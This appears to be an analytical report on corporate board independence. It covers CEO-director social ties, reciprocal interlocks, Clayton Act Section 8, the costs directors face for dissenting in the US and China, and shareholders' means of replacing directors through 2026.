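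At Cardinal Health in 2000, ten of the thirteen directors were conventionally independent. One of the ten came from the chief executive's hometown, had attended the same university and had given the chief executive's son a job at his own firm. Another had also attended that university and had specialized in the same field as the chief executive. Three more had informal ties, which left five of the thirteen who were conventionally independent and had no informal ties to the chief executive.

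Conventional independence made no significant difference to the chief executive's pay. But at companies whose boards were also socially independent, total pay was $3.3 million lower on average, in a sample where the average was $12.8 million. Among conventionally independent boards, those that were not socially independent tied the chief executive's pay and dismissal less closely to performance. The number of socially linked directors grew with the chief executive's time in office, much as Co-option does.

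One could object that complex companies need both an expensive chief executive and a board that gets along with him. Hwang and Kim reasonably reply that complexity does not explain why the extra pay was associated with worse operating performance afterwards. Some other weakness in these companies could still explain both the pay and the performance.

A more basic problem with their measure is that it captures similarity as well as acquaintance. Suppose any two senior executives have a 10% chance of sharing each of the five features. About 41% of pairs would share at least one feature, but only 8% would share two or more. The two Cardinal directors whom Hwang and Kim describe in detail each shared two features with the chief executive, which is much better evidence of a real bond than sharing one.

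Later findings differ on which ties raise pay. Balsam, Kwack and Lee (2017), in *Network connections, CEO compensation and involuntary turnover*, found higher pay where the chief executive and a director had a mutual friend, but not where they were directly connected. They suggest that directors with visible ties avoid provoking outrage, which would fit managerial power theory. Chief executives with either kind of tie were forced out less often.

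Evidence on dismissal from outside the United States is similar. Bang Dang Nguyen's study of French companies, summarized in IEDP's *Corporate Governance and the Old Boys' Network*, found that a connected chief executive was almost three times less likely to lose the job for the same poor performance. The results on dismissal are therefore more consistent than those on pay, so an assessor who finds close ties should look first at how the board has treated a failing executive.

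### Powerful chief executives and connected directors

Fracassi and Tate studied 2,083 companies from the S&P 1500 between 2000 and 2007, a broader sample than Hwang and Kim's. Their main measure of a chief executive's power was the number of provisions, out of six, that the company had to shield its managers from shareholders. Companies with more of these provisions appointed new directors with more existing ties to the chief executive. A count one standard deviation higher was associated with about 18% more ties.

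The link was weaker when Fracassi and Tate measured power by whether the chief executive was also chairman and president, and it was not significant when they used years in office. Differences in power also explained very little of the variation between appointments. Powerful chief executives may simply recruit people whose abilities they know, which would save the company a search. But the pattern also appeared when Fracassi and Tate counted only ties through clubs and charities, and people who run a museum together learn little about how well each would oversee a company.

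To find out whether these directors harmed shareholders, the study looked at directors who died or reached the company's mandatory retirement age, because such departures have less to do with recent performance than resignations do. It found 151 such departures among independent directors with a tie to the chief executive and 816 among those without one. It then compared the change in Tobin's Q, the ratio of a company's market value to the book value of its assets, around departures in the two groups.

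The ratio rose by about 7% more when the departing director had a tie to the chief executive. This is some of the best evidence that personal ties cost shareholders money, but it is not conclusive. The main estimate was significant only at the 10% level, only 17 of the 151 departures were deaths, and investors can see a retirement coming years ahead. The gain was largest at companies where shareholders had weak rights, but the difference from other companies was not statistically significant.

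The harm might arise through acquisitions. Boards have to approve large takeovers, and the companies with many connected directors made more of them. Their bids cost their own shareholders $473 million on average, or $354 million more than other companies' bids did.

Fracassi and Tate found no significant change in the share of connected directors after the independence rules of the early 2000s, even though formal independence rose. Kim and Lu (2016), in *Are Executive Suite Independence and Board Independence Interrelated?*, found that chief executives whose boards had to become more independent surrounded themselves with top executives they already knew. This did not happen where the chief executive gained social ties to the independent directors, so one kind of tie seems to substitute for the other. An assessor should therefore also map the chief executive's ties to senior managers, who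 prepare much of what the board reads.

### When two chief executives sit on each other's boards

Two companies have a reciprocal interlock when the person who runs each one sits on the other's board. For example, Ruth runs Northfield and sits on Calder's board, while Owen runs Calder and sits on Northfield's. If only Owen had a seat, he might help to set Ruth's pay, but she would have no say over his. Because both have seats, each can reward or punish the other.

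Under the stock exchange tests, Owen cannot count as independent at Northfield if Ruth sits on the committee that sets pay at Calder. If both stay off the pay committees, their reciprocal board seats alone disqualify neither of them, even though each still votes on the other's strategy and possible dismissal.

Hallock (1997), in *Reciprocally Interlocking Boards of Directors and Executive Compensation*, recorded who held 9,804 board seats at 773 of the largest American companies in 1992. At about 8% of the companies, the current chief executive sat on the board of another company whose current chief executive sat on theirs. About 20% had a looser link, in which a current or retired employee of each company sat on the other's board.

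In *Why Do CEOs Reciprocally Sit on Each Other's Boards?* (2001, final version 2005), Fich and White found linked chief executives at 87 of 610 companies, or 14%. They used Hallock's data on directors, so much of the gap between 8% and 14% probably comes from how they selected and counted companies.

| Pay measure | Gap at companies with linked chief executives | After adjusting for size and other differences | After also treating business partners as not linked |
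|---|---|---|---|
| Salary and bonus | 46% | 7% | 17% |
| Salary, bonus and benefits | 46% | 4% | 14% |
| All pay, including exercised options | 52% | 0.4% | −3% |

These are Hallock's estimates for 1992. The original gap shrinks so much because large companies pay more and are also more likely to have interlocks. None of the adjusted figures in the table is statistically significant, including the 17% that Hallock reports in his summary. The evidence is somewhat better for the looser links between any employees. Once he set aside companies that did business with each other, pay including benefits was about 18% higher at companies with these looser links, a statistically significant difference.

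Benefits such as insurance and club memberships showed the largest effect. Among companies that provided any, they were worth 57% more where employees of any rank linked the two boards. Benefits are harder for outsiders to notice than salary, so the camouflage argument would lead us to expect a difference here.

Hallock also compared the largest companies in 1976 and 1992. The share with looser interlocks rose from about 8% to 29%, while the pay gap associated with them shrank from about 21% of salary and bonus to roughly half that.

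A different test comes from the 1990s, when Congress limited the tax deduction for executive pay but exempted performance pay approved by outside directors. *Executive Compensation, Interlocked Compensation Committees, and the 162(M) Cap on Tax Deductibility* reports that salaries fell significantly for executives who dropped their interlocks because of the law. Following the same people over time is better than comparing different companies, but the law also encouraged companies to replace salary with bonuses, so lower salaries may not mean lower total pay.

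Fich and White studied which companies had chief executives who sat on each other's boards, but did not estimate any effect on pay. These reciprocal seats were more common where directors held many other board seats, the board met less often and stock options made up less of the chief executive's pay. In a smaller sample of 350 companies, they were also more likely if the chief executive sat on the nominating committee. Having the head of a supplier or customer on the board made no significant difference, which counts against the idea that companies mainly use reciprocal seats to strengthen business relationships.

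In separate work, Fich and White studied pairs of directors who serve together on a second company's board. They report that each pair added about $143,000, or 13%, to the chief executive's salary and bonus. This figure is hard to take literally, because the average company in their sample had about twelve pairs, which would add more than the entire average salary and bonus. We also learn very little about a particular board by finding a pair, since 87% of the companies had at least one.

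Reciprocal seats are probably less common now than in these counts, which are more than thirty years old. In Fracassi and Tate's data for 2000–2007, only 1.3% of outside directors in a given year served alongside the chief executive at another company, a category that includes every reciprocal seat. That is about 0.11 such directors per company, so at most roughly 11% of companies had a reciprocal link, and the true share must have been lower. Sitting chief executives have since taken fewer outside seats, partly because large investors object to overcommitted directors. For a single company, the proxy statements of the companies concerned show whether a reciprocal link exists.

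### What the Clayton Act forbids

American law prohibits some shared directors, but the aim is to protect competition. Section 8 of the Clayton Act, an antitrust law of 1914, bars one person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations, with some exceptions. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the law alongside the Justice Department, adjusts the section's size limits every January, most recently in *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 8 of the Clayton Act* (2026).

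The ban applies when each corporation has capital, surplus and undivided profits of more than $54,402,000, according to Lewis Rice's *FTC Increases HSR Thresholds and Filing Fees for 2026* (2026). It does not apply if either company's sales of products that compete with the other's are below $5,440,200. The law also exempts companies whose competing products make up a very small share of their sales.

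Regulators largely ignored Section 8 for decades before reviving it in 2022. That October, the Justice Department announced that seven directors had resigned from five companies' boards in response to its concerns. In August 2023, the FTC reached a settlement that kept the investment firm Quantum Energy Partners off the board of the gas producer EQT, the FTC's first formal Section 8 case in about forty years. Two Warner Bros. Discovery directors resigned in 2024 after the Justice Department began to investigate their links to the cable company Charter. In *FTC Announces Revised Thresholds for HSR Filings and Interlocking Directorates* (2026), Squire Patton Boggs expects enforcement to stay elevated.

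Section 8 would apply to Northfield and Calder only if they competed. Ruth would then break the law by running one company while sitting on the other's board, even if Owen had no seat on her company's board. If Northfield makes tractors and Calder sells insurance, the two can exchange board seats freely. The law is meant to stop rivals from coordinating prices or sharing plans, and executives' leniency about each other's pay does not reduce competition between a tractor maker and an insurer. Compliance with Section 8 is therefore no evidence that a board is independent of its management.

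### What connected directors can add

Chief executives confide more in directors they trust, and a board can't give useful advice on a problem it hasn't heard about. Connected directors can also bring news from other companies.

In *Director Appointments*, Cai, Nguyen and Walkling examined 9,923 appointments between 2003 and 2014. Professional ties to the existing board helped companies recruit people with new skills and more varied backgrounds. Complex companies and those in competitive industries used such ties more, and investors reacted better when they did. But stock price reactions and shareholder votes were less favorable when the new director had a tie to the chief executive. A colleague of another director may therefore bring most of the benefits of a connection with less harm to oversight.

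Cai and colleagues also found that educational and social ties had little effect, which conflicts with Hwang and Kim's results. The two studies measured different outcomes, and investors' first reaction to an appointment may not reflect a friendship that affects a pay decision years later. Still, the disagreement is a reason to give a shared employer more weight than a shared university.

Kim and Lu found a similar trade-off among executives. Closer ties between the chief executive and other top managers were associated with better operating performance at companies that were hard for outsiders to learn about, but not at companies that were easy to learn about.

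### Comparing ties with chance

Some ties will turn up on almost any board. If each of eight outside directors independently has a probability *p* of a tie to the chief executive, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)⁸.

If each director has a 16% chance of being connected, as in Fracassi and Tate, and ties are independent of one another, about 75% of eight-director boards would have at least one connected director. About 12% would have three or more, and only about 0.4% would have five or more. Finding one connected director is therefore unremarkable, but finding five would need an explanation.

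However, the 16% is the rate on real boards, so it already includes any favoritism in how companies choose directors. A proper baseline for chance has to come from people the company could have appointed. Hallock built a simple one by randomly shuffling the people in his data among the board seats 999 times. In the real data, 20% of companies were linked, five times the rate in the shuffled data, so chance alone would have linked about 4%.

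That shuffle understates how often links arise by chance, because it was as likely to place a Boston banker on the board of a Houston oil company as on one near home. Real companies recruit within their own region and industry and from companies of similar size, which produces links without favoritism. Cai and colleagues compared new directors with potential candidates and found that 69% had professional ties to the existing board, compared with 13% of all candidates. A candidate with a tie was therefore about fifteen times as likely to get a seat as one without. Connected candidates may also have been better qualified, so this ratio does not measure favoritism alone.

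For a single company, an assessor can list several plausible alternatives to each director, matched on age, career, industry and region, and compare the two groups' ties to the chief executive. The search must be equally thorough for both groups, because spending ten hours on the real directors and ten minutes on the alternatives would create a difference by itself. The assessor can also count the real directors' ties to the chief executives of similar companies nearby. If they have as many ties to those executives as to their own, the board probably reflects a dense local elite rather than the chief executive's own friendships.

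The formula above assumes that ties arise independently, but they often come in clusters. In 2001, 56% of Citigroup's directors had a tie to its chief executive, Sandy Weill, compared with a banking average of 14%. Under the formula, such a board would almost never arise by chance. But Weill had run Travelers before it merged with Citicorp, and several of the directors had worked at Travelers too, so one merger accounts for a number of the ties. Those directors are no more independent of Weill as a result, but he may not have picked them one by one.

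## Checking what happens to directors who dissent

An assessor can use a map of directors' ties to guess which directors would find it hard to oppose the chief executive. To learn whether directors suffer for opposing management, the assessor has to find some who did and check whether they kept their seats. Such directors are rare because recorded board votes are almost always unanimous.

### Why directors keep quiet

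Warther (1998), in *Board effectiveness and board dissent*, modeled a board whose members each have some private information about how good management is. Management can remove a director who votes against it, unless enough other directors vote the same way to remove management. Directors with doubts therefore stay quiet unless they think the others probably share them, so they learn little about each other's views. Such a board votes unanimously in ordinary years but can still act when the news is very bad.

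A simple calculation gives a sense of how strong this pressure can be. Let *G* be what a director gains if an objection succeeds, *L* what the director loses if it fails, and *p* the chance that enough colleagues will join in. Objecting pays only if

*pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, or *p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*).

Directors of S&P 500 companies earned an average of $321,220 in 2023 (Eckstein and Granov, 2024, *The Sound of Silence in Corporate Director Resignations*). Suppose a director expects to serve three more years at that rate, owns $1 million of stock, and thinks a new chief executive would raise its value by 5%. The potential loss, *L*, is then about $964,000 and the potential gain, *G*, is $50,000, so on financial grounds alone the director should object only if at least 95% sure of winning. Real directors also care about their legal duties and reputations, which lowers the threshold.

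A unanimous vote doesn't prove that directors were afraid to dissent. They may have agreed with the proposal, or one of them may have objected by phone a week earlier and the chief executive changed the proposal before the meeting. That objection would be good oversight, but the vote would look the same on the record as if no one had questioned the proposal.

### What American companies have to report

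American companies don't publish how individual directors voted, and minutes often record a decision without naming anyone who argued against it. The main public record of dissent is Form 8-K, which a company must file with the SEC within four business days of a director's resignation or refusal to stand for re-election. If the director left over a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, the company must briefly describe the circumstances and give the director a copy. If the director disputes the account in a letter, the company must file the letter within two business days of receiving it.

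Until August 2004, this rule required a company to disclose a dispute only if the departing director described it in a letter and asked the company to make it public. Now the company must disclose the dispute if an executive officer knows it is why the director left.

Companies still report hardly any disputes. Eckstein and Granov collected 3,825 filings from 2016 to 2024 about departing directors and senior executives at S&P 500 companies. Only four (about 0.1%), covering twelve directors, cited a disagreement. The rate for directors alone must be higher, because the total includes executives. The sample also covers only companies that were in the index when the data were collected, which leaves out many that got into serious trouble. An earlier study they cite put the rate at about 1.6% for departures between 2004 and 2012.

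The largest of the four cases illustrates Warther's model fairly well. In 2016, six directors of the pipeline company Williams tried to remove the chief executive, Alan Armstrong. When they failed, all six resigned. An assessor who counted only formally independent directors would have missed another case, that of Steven Shulman, who left the board of Walgreens in 2022 after the company declined to class him as independent and therefore kept him out of several meetings.

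Company filings do not always disclose disputes with departing directors. Meta reported in 2022 that Peter Thiel would not stand for re-election and mentioned no disagreement, but news reports later described his objections to the company's spending on virtual reality. Hewlett-Packard faced SEC proceedings over a misleading account of why Thomas Perkins quit its board in 2006. Perkins had objected strongly when the board asked another director to resign.

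Directors have their own reasons to leave quietly. Much of their pay comes in stock, which tends to fall when someone resigns in protest. Two Delaware rulings from 2013, Puda Coal and Fuqi, raised the possibility that directors who resign when they suspect wrongdoing could be personally liable for abandoning their duties. Eckstein and Granov argue that other companies treat outspoken directors as troublemakers.

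Agrawal and Chen (2017), in *Boardroom brawls*, studied American directors who did explain why they resigned. Gerdes, in a University of Alabama article also called *Boardroom Brawls*, reports that Agrawal and Chen found about 1,100 resignations with a letter from the director between 1994 and 2006, and traced 181 of them to a dispute. That is about 16% of the resignations with letters, and directors who wrote letters were probably angrier than most. Directors with short tenures were more likely to be involved in disputes, as were entrepreneurs, venture capitalists and investment bankers. The companies had been performing poorly, and their stock fell when the dispute became public. Agrawal and Chen did not examine whether these directors found other board seats, leaving that to a later project.

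### Recorded votes in China

China has much better data because, since 2004, its listed companies have had to disclose when an independent director votes against a proposal or abstains, along with the director's name and reasons. Independent directors there may not have material business ties to the company or represent an outside investor with more than 1% of the shares. They can serve at most two three-year terms.

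In *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, Jiang, Wan and Zhao (2016) collected every dissenting vote by independent directors of listed Chinese companies from 2004 to 2012. They found 859 disputed proposals at 609 meetings, about 0.6% of all board meetings. Over the period, 5.9% of independent directors dissented at least once. Dissent was also rare in Israel, where a study of board minutes that they cite found directors disagreeing with the chief executive in about 2% of meetings. In the Chinese sample, 92% of the disputed proposals still passed, but the companies' stock fell by 2% to 2.6% on average around the announcement of the dissent, and regulators almost always opened an investigation.

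Jiang and colleagues then compared dissenters with other independent directors.

| Outcome | Dissenters | Other independent directors |
|---|---|---|
| Reappointed | 44.6% | 55.6% |
| Left before the term ended | 10.7% | 7.1% |
| Seats lost at other companies, for directors with several | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| New seats elsewhere within three years | 0.15 more than colleagues | – |

Dissenters were thus more likely to lose their seats on the boards where they had objected. The third row helps to rule out the possibility that they left simply because they were tired of serving on boards, since they did not leave their other boards any faster.

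The extra risk of losing a seat and the gain in new ones are about the same size, so dissent had little net effect on the number of seats a Chinese director held. Both effects were concentrated among lesser-known directors and were small for those whom newspapers had already written about.

The votes also help to interpret a lack of dissent. When independent directors split over the same proposal, those in their first term were about five percentage points less likely to dissent than those in their second, who could not be reappointed. In a comparison across companies, that difference disappeared and even reversed slightly. Jiang and colleagues think managers hold back dubious proposals when directors are ready to object. If so, a board with no dissenting votes may be either very weak or strong.

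In *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards* (2013, later published in a journal), Ma and Khanna studied when Chinese directors dissent. Directors were more likely to dissent once the chairman who had appointed them was gone. In China the chairman usually has more power than the chief executive, so this is close to a direct test of whether directors feel they owe something to the person who chose them. The study also found that 27% of dissent came in the last 60 days before either the chairman or the director left, which is only 4% of a director's average tenure, so the rate was about nine times that at other times. Some of those directors may have left because of the dispute, which would inflate the figure, but that doesn't explain the cases where the chairman was leaving.

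Ma and Khanna found worse career outcomes for dissenters than Jiang and colleagues did. Dissenters in Ma and Khanna's study were significantly more likely to leave the market for directorships, at an estimated cost of more than 10% of annual income. The two studies used different records. Jiang and colleagues counted votes and compared directors on the same board. They describe Ma and Khanna's source as the joint opinions that independent directors issue on major decisions. Both findings could also be right, if dissent ends some directors' careers and helps others'.

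A later study of Chinese directors, *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?*, supports Ma and Khanna. Investors valued the directors' objections, but directors who objected tended to lose directorships. I therefore think it is reasonably well established that dissenting directors tend to lose their original seat, but doubtful that they are rewarded elsewhere.

Newer work shows that directors respond to penalties from regulators as well as from management. According to *Directors’ Incentives from Potential Penalties*, Chinese directors were more likely to vote against management after regulators punished someone they knew from another board for negligence. In *The Economics of Independent Director Exit and Voice*, Yang finds that more directors resigned after China passed a law that sharply raised the fines for failing to detect false accounts, especially from companies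 at high risk of misreporting. Many of those who resigned had first dissented on a proposal about financial reporting. They probably left to protect themselves, so an assessor shouldn't assume that every dissenter who leaves was forced out.

Khanna and Ma suspect that directors in other countries dissent at least this often. In a 2013 summary of their study, they argue that Chinese boards work harder to settle disagreements in private because any dissent becomes public. But American directors also have more pay to lose. The average independent director in the Jiang sample earned about $6,840 a year, roughly a fiftieth of the S&P 500 figure.

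### Cold shoulders and flattery

A director who dissents can also be punished without losing a seat. In *Keeping Directors In Line*, Westphal and Khanna (2003) studied American directors who had taken part in changes that gave a board more control over its managers (Poonam Khanna, not Ma's co-author Tarun Khanna). Fellow directors on their other boards tended to respond with "social distancing", for example by leaving them out of informal discussions. Directors treated this way were less likely to support such changes again. The punishment happened at companies other than the one where the director had taken part in the change, so an assessor who studies only one company's records will not find it.

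Agreeable directors are more likely to gain further board seats. Westphal and Stern (2007), in *Flattery will get you everywhere (especially if you are a male caucasian)*, surveyed 760 outside directors about how they behaved toward their colleagues, then tracked for two years which of them joined a board where one of those colleagues was chief executive or sat on the nominating committee. The best predictor was ingratiation, meaning flattery, favors and conforming to others' opinions, as the Stanford Social Innovation Review (2007) reports. Monitoring management did not help. The performance of the director's current company made little difference, according to Emerald's *Conformity, flattery, and favors, more than competence, make for influence*. Women and members of ethnic minorities gained less from the same flattery.

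Westphal and Stern had earlier studied managers hoping for a first board seat. According to Kellogg Insight (2008), a manager who, over a year, challenged the chief executive's strategic opinions one fewer time, paid two more compliments and did one more personal favor was 64% more likely to join a board on which that chief executive sat. This is a relative increase, so a 5% chance would become about 8%. Because the figure combines three kinds of behavior, we can't tell how much of the increase came from challenging the chief executive less.

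These findings are hard to reconcile with Jiang and colleagues' finding that dissenters gained new board seats, but the two countries recruit directors differently. Executives of other companies made up about half of independent directors in the United States but only 14% in the Chinese sample, where professors were the largest group. An American director's next seat is more likely to depend on people who are, or have been, questioned by a board themselves.

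### When shareholders do the punishing

Directors who go along with management take a risk too. Vyacheslav Fos and Margarita Tsoutsoura found in 2014 that American directors who faced a proxy contest went on to lose board seats, both at the targeted company and at others. The researchers compared directors who were up for election during the contest with colleagues on the same board who were not, so the company's poor results can't easily account for the difference.

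This gives directors a reason to keep shareholders happy, but probably a weaker one than the need to be renominated, because contests are rare and renomination comes up at the end of every term. The penalty is also poorly targeted, since it falls on whoever is on the ballot that year, including a director who has spent three years arguing with the chief executive.

### Comparing dissenters with their colleagues

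An assessor with access to a company's internal records can test whether dissent is costly there.

1. List every objection in the minutes, votes, emails and resignation letters, with its date. Decide what counts as an objection before looking up who left, or it will be tempting to remember the objections of people who did.
2. Match each dissenter with colleagues who considered the same proposal, were of similar age and were equally close to a term limit or retirement age. Colleagues on the same board also share the company's results, which takes care of most differences in performance.
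3. Follow both groups for at least three years. Record who left early, who was not renominated, who lost a committee post, and who gained or lost seats elsewhere.
4. For each departure, find out whether the director wanted to stay and who decided otherwise.

The matching in the second step can change the conclusion. Suppose that over a decade ten directors dissented and thirty did not. At the end of their terms, seven of the ten dissenters left (70%), compared with fifteen of the other thirty (50%). But six of the dissenters and ten of the others had reached a term limit. Among those who could have stayed, one of four dissenters and five of twenty others left, which is 25% in both groups. The apparent punishment came entirely from the term limit. This could easily happen in practice, because directors in their last term are the most willing to object.

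A comparison that ignored age would also make dissent look safer than it was, because older directors are closer to retirement and, in the Chinese data, were less likely to dissent.

Company performance matters most when the assessor has to compare different companies, for instance because all of a board's independent directors resigned together. All seven independent directors of the genetic testing company 23andMe resigned together in September 2024, after months without an acceptable proposal from the chief executive, Anne Wojcicki, to take the company private. Intelligize's *Mass Resignation of 23andMe Directors Caps Year Beset by Board Drama* quotes their letter, which said that they "differ on the strategic direction for the Company going forward". Since no independent colleague remained, the right comparison would be with boards of companies in similar trouble. Fahlenbrach, Low and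 Stulz (2015) found that worse results, restated earnings and lawsuits tend to follow when independent directors leave unexpectedly, evidently because some directors leave when they see trouble coming.

A single board rarely has more than a handful of dissenters, so even a large gap may be due to chance. A formal test usually needs cases from many years or several companies. If the list of objections is empty, the assessor can compare early drafts of proposals with the versions the board approved. Unanimous votes are no cause for concern if directors' questions had already led to smaller pay awards or abandoned acquisitions. They are much harder to defend if the board approved every draft unchanged for ten years, including some bad ones.

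## Testing whether shareholders can replace directors

Directors have less reason to fear the chief executive if shareholders can decide who keeps a seat. American shareholders have four ways to try, and the table lists them from weakest to strongest. *2026 Proxy Season Review* (Marchis-Mouren and Lapore, 2026), a report for the Conference Board, a business research group, provides the figures. They cover companies in the Russell 3000, an index of most of the American stock market, in the first half of 2026, when most annual meetings take place.

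| Tool | Who can use it | Cost to the shareholder | Use in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding votes | Anyone with a vote | Nothing, unless they campaign publicly | 255 directors got less than 70% of the votes |
| Majority-vote rule | Applies automatically once a company adopts it | Nothing | 50 directors got less than half |
| Proxy access | Usually holders of 3% of the stock for three years | Mostly legal fees | Almost none |
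| Proxy contest | Any holder who meets the company's nomination rules | Often millions of dollars | 36 contests |

### Voting against a nominee

The average nominee got just over 95% of the votes. Fifty nominees, well under 1% of the total, got less than half, down from 64 two years earlier. Even they could keep their seats, because neither plurality voting nor a majority standard by itself forces out an unopposed incumbent.

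Shareholders seem to use these votes to criticize how boards choose their members. Chairs of nominating committees averaged 90.9% support, the lowest of any committee chairs, and 52 of them received less than 70%.

A large shareholder can make a protest much stronger. In January 2026 John Gottwald, who owned 19.6% of the manufacturer Tredegar, published a letter urging it to sell its businesses. Two of its directors then got only 32% and 35% of the vote, according to Boardroom Alpha's *2026 Proxy Season Scorecard* (2026). Even if Gottwald voted all his shares against them, more than half of the other votes were probably against them.

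### A shareholder's nominee on the company's ballot

Proxy access lets a shareholder put a nominee in the company's proxy materials without paying to send separate ones. In 2010, the SEC adopted a rule that would have given this right to shareholders who had held at least 3% of the voting stock for three years, as National Law Review's *Appeals Court Vacates SEC's Proxy Access Rule* explains. The Business Roundtable and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce sued, and a federal appeals court struck down the rule in July 2011.

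The court faulted the SEC's economic analysis rather than the idea of proxy access. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *D.C. Circuit vacates SEC Proxy Access Rule* (2011) quotes the court as saying that the agency had "inconsistently and opportunistically framed the costs and benefits of the rule". The SEC had also contradicted itself and failed to answer serious objections, according to Justia's *Business Roundtable, et al. v. SEC* (2011).

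Shareholders then sought proxy access one company at a time. They proposed access bylaws under Rule 14a-8, which requires companies to include qualifying shareholder proposals in their proxy materials. *Lobby Day* (McRitchie, 2026) says that access spread from 6 companies to about 800. Most of these bylaws copied the SEC's requirement of 3% ownership for three years and limited shareholders' nominees to about a fifth of the board.

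Investors have hardly ever used proxy access bylaws to nominate directors. Few hedge funds hold a stock for the required three years, and the index funds that easily qualify don't nominate directors. An access bylaw is therefore weak evidence that shareholders can replace directors, although it does show that the board made a concession.

### The proxy contest and the universal card

A shareholder who wants to replace directors usually has to run a proxy contest. The challenger bears the full cost, win or lose, but gets only part of any gain, which *Low-Cost Shareholder Activism* describes as a free-rider problem. Let *s* be the challenger's share of the stock, *G* the gain in the company's value if the challenger wins, *p* the chance of winning and *C* the cost. A contest pays only if

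*p* × *s* × *G* > *C*.

Suppose a fund owns 5% of a $2 billion company and expects new directors to raise the company's value by 10%, or $200 million. The fund's share of the gain would be $10 million. In 2013 Nickolay Gantchev estimated the average cost of a campaign that ended in a proxy contest at about $10.7 million, so at that cost the fund would lose money even if it were certain to win.

Until August 2022, the company and the challenger in a contested board election each sent out their own proxy card, and a shareholder voting by proxy generally had to pick one. The universal proxy card lists all the nominees, so shareholders can vote for some from each side. But the challenger must solicit holders of at least 67% of the voting power.

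Axios' *Activists' Pyrrhic victory on proxy voting rules* (2024) reported that challengers' share of seats fell, although many people had expected the card to help them. Investors who can mix candidates from both sides can replace the weakest incumbent and keep the rest, which helps a challenger who wants one seat but hurts one who wants the whole board. Saffari (2026), in *2026 Proxy Season Review*, considers a board majority nearly impossible to win under the new card. In 32 of the 36 contests the Conference Board counted, challengers sought only some of the seats.

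Most challengers now settle before the vote. Of the 98 activist campaigns that ended in 2026 in Saffari's data, six reached a vote. Activists gained 58 seats, 57 of them by settlement. Governance Intelligence (2026) reports similar figures from the data firm Diligent, with 84 of 85 seats gained by settlement. Boardroom Alpha lists wins at two companies, so the count of one seat won by vote may be slightly low.

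*2026 Proxy Season Trends* (Crozier, Wolf and Kovacs, 2026) gives a rough success rate for challengers at companies worth at least $250 million. Of the eleven challengers whose contests had ended by June 1, one won a vote, five got seats by settling, and five got none. Challengers choose their targets carefully, so the rate would probably be lower at a typical company.

The universal card is only one possible cause of the shift to settlements. Crozier and colleagues think it made votes harder to predict, which gives both sides a reason to settle, but they also point to changes at the large institutions and the firms that advise them.

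### Engine No. 1 at ExxonMobil

The best-known recent contest took place in 2021, before the universal proxy card. Engine No. 1, a new investment firm that held about 0.02% of ExxonMobil's stock, nominated four candidates to the company's twelve-member board. A 10% rise in the share price would have earned the firm only about $5 million, so it could not reasonably expect to recover its costs that way, though a victory could establish its reputation.

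Other investors were already unhappy with ExxonMobil. In 2019, Federated Hermes recommended votes against two of the board's committees over the company's response to climate change (Federated Hermes, 2021). ExxonMobil appointed three new directors of its own choosing in early 2021, after the challenge had begun.

Investors voted about 3.05 billion of the 4.23 billion shares entitled to vote, or 72.0%, according to ExxonMobil (2021). Engine No. 1's shares made up about 0.03% of those voted, so it depended almost entirely on other shareholders' votes. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street each backed at least two of its candidates.

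Sixteen candidates stood for twelve seats, and the twelve with the most votes won. Three of Engine No. 1's four candidates, Gregory Goff, Kaisa Hietala and Alexander Karsner, won seats, as ExxonMobil's announcement of the final result shows. The fourth, Anders Runevad, lost. Three incumbents left the board, including one whom ExxonMobil had appointed that winter. Darren Woods, the chairman and chief executive, kept his seat.

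The new directors' effect on the company is less clear. In January 2022 ExxonMobil set a goal of net-zero emissions from its own operations by 2050, but it had started a low-carbon business before the vote. It also kept expanding in oil, and in 2024 it completed its purchase of the shale producer Pioneer for about $60 billion. Three directors out of twelve could argue for a different strategy but not impose one, and the public record does not show which decisions they influenced.

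In 2022 the board put all three on its own slate, and its nominees received an average of 96% of the vote, according to ExxonMobil's *Summary of 2022 Proxy Voting Results* (2022). The board may have come to value the three, or the three may have become easier to work with.

### Staggered boards, poison pills and nomination rules

On a staggered board, only about a third of the directors face election each year, so a challenger needs two annual meetings to win a majority. Shareholders of most Delaware companies with such boards can't remove directors between those meetings without cause. A staggered board matters less to a challenger who wants a single seat, but it still protects any director who isn't up for election that year. At ExxonMobil, by contrast, all twelve seats were up for election at once. Shareholders dislike staggered boards, and all eight proposals in early 2026 to end them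 passed, with average support of 82%.

A poison pill stops a challenger from buying enough votes to replace directors. If anyone's stake passes a set level, often between 10% and 20%, the other shareholders can buy new stock at a discount, which dilutes the large holder. The challenger therefore has to persuade other investors.

Advance-notice bylaws, which are less visible, set a deadline for nominations and require information about the nominees and their backers. A board has good reason to want both, because shareholders should know who is behind a candidate. But it can also demand so much information that it can reject almost any nomination. In *Kellner v. AIM ImmunoTech Inc*, the Delaware Supreme Court's leading opinion on these bylaws, Seitz (2024) cites a count of more than 685 companies that amended theirs in response to the universal proxy card.

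AIM ImmunoTech was a small drug company with a four-member board that included its chief executive. In 2022 the board rejected two nominations from a group of investors who had concealed some of their backers and whose associates included people convicted of fraud. The board then rewrote the company's bylaws. In August 2023 Ted Kellner, a major stockholder, submitted a twenty-page notice nominating himself and two others, which the board also rejected.

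One of the new bylaws was a single sentence of 1,099 words. The chairman testified that if the directors had read it line by line, they "would still be in the meeting". Another required disclosure of ten years of arrangements involving any listed company. Several covered such a broad group of associates that a nominator might have to investigate people he had never met.

The court first asked whether each bylaw was valid, meaning lawful, consistent with the company's charter and about a proper subject. Only the 1,099-word bylaw failed this test, because it was unintelligible. The court then asked whether the board had acted fairly. A board must have a proper motive and be responding to a real threat, and its response must be proportionate and leave shareholders a genuine choice.

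AIM's board faced a real threat, given the group's earlier concealment. But the court concluded that the board's main purpose was to defeat Kellner and keep control, so the board could not enforce any of the six disputed bylaws. The court still granted Kellner no relief, because he and his nominees had also given misleading answers. The ruling came eleven months after his nomination. Courts can therefore restrain abusive bylaws, but a challenger may win the legal argument long after the election.

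### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Since 2025 the SEC has made it harder for shareholders to put pressure on boards without a proxy contest. In February 2025 it warned large holders that pressing a company for changes could require them to disclose more, which made index funds more cautious in meetings with management. In November its staff stopped judging most disputes over whether companies could exclude shareholder proposals. In January 2026 the staff objected to small holders using a public filing system to campaign on votes.

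In September 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed abolishing Rule 14a-8, arguing that the rule exceeds the agency's authority and intrudes on state law. The proposal would not change nominations or the universal proxy card, but it would remove the main way shareholders won proxy access and pressed for majority voting and annual elections.

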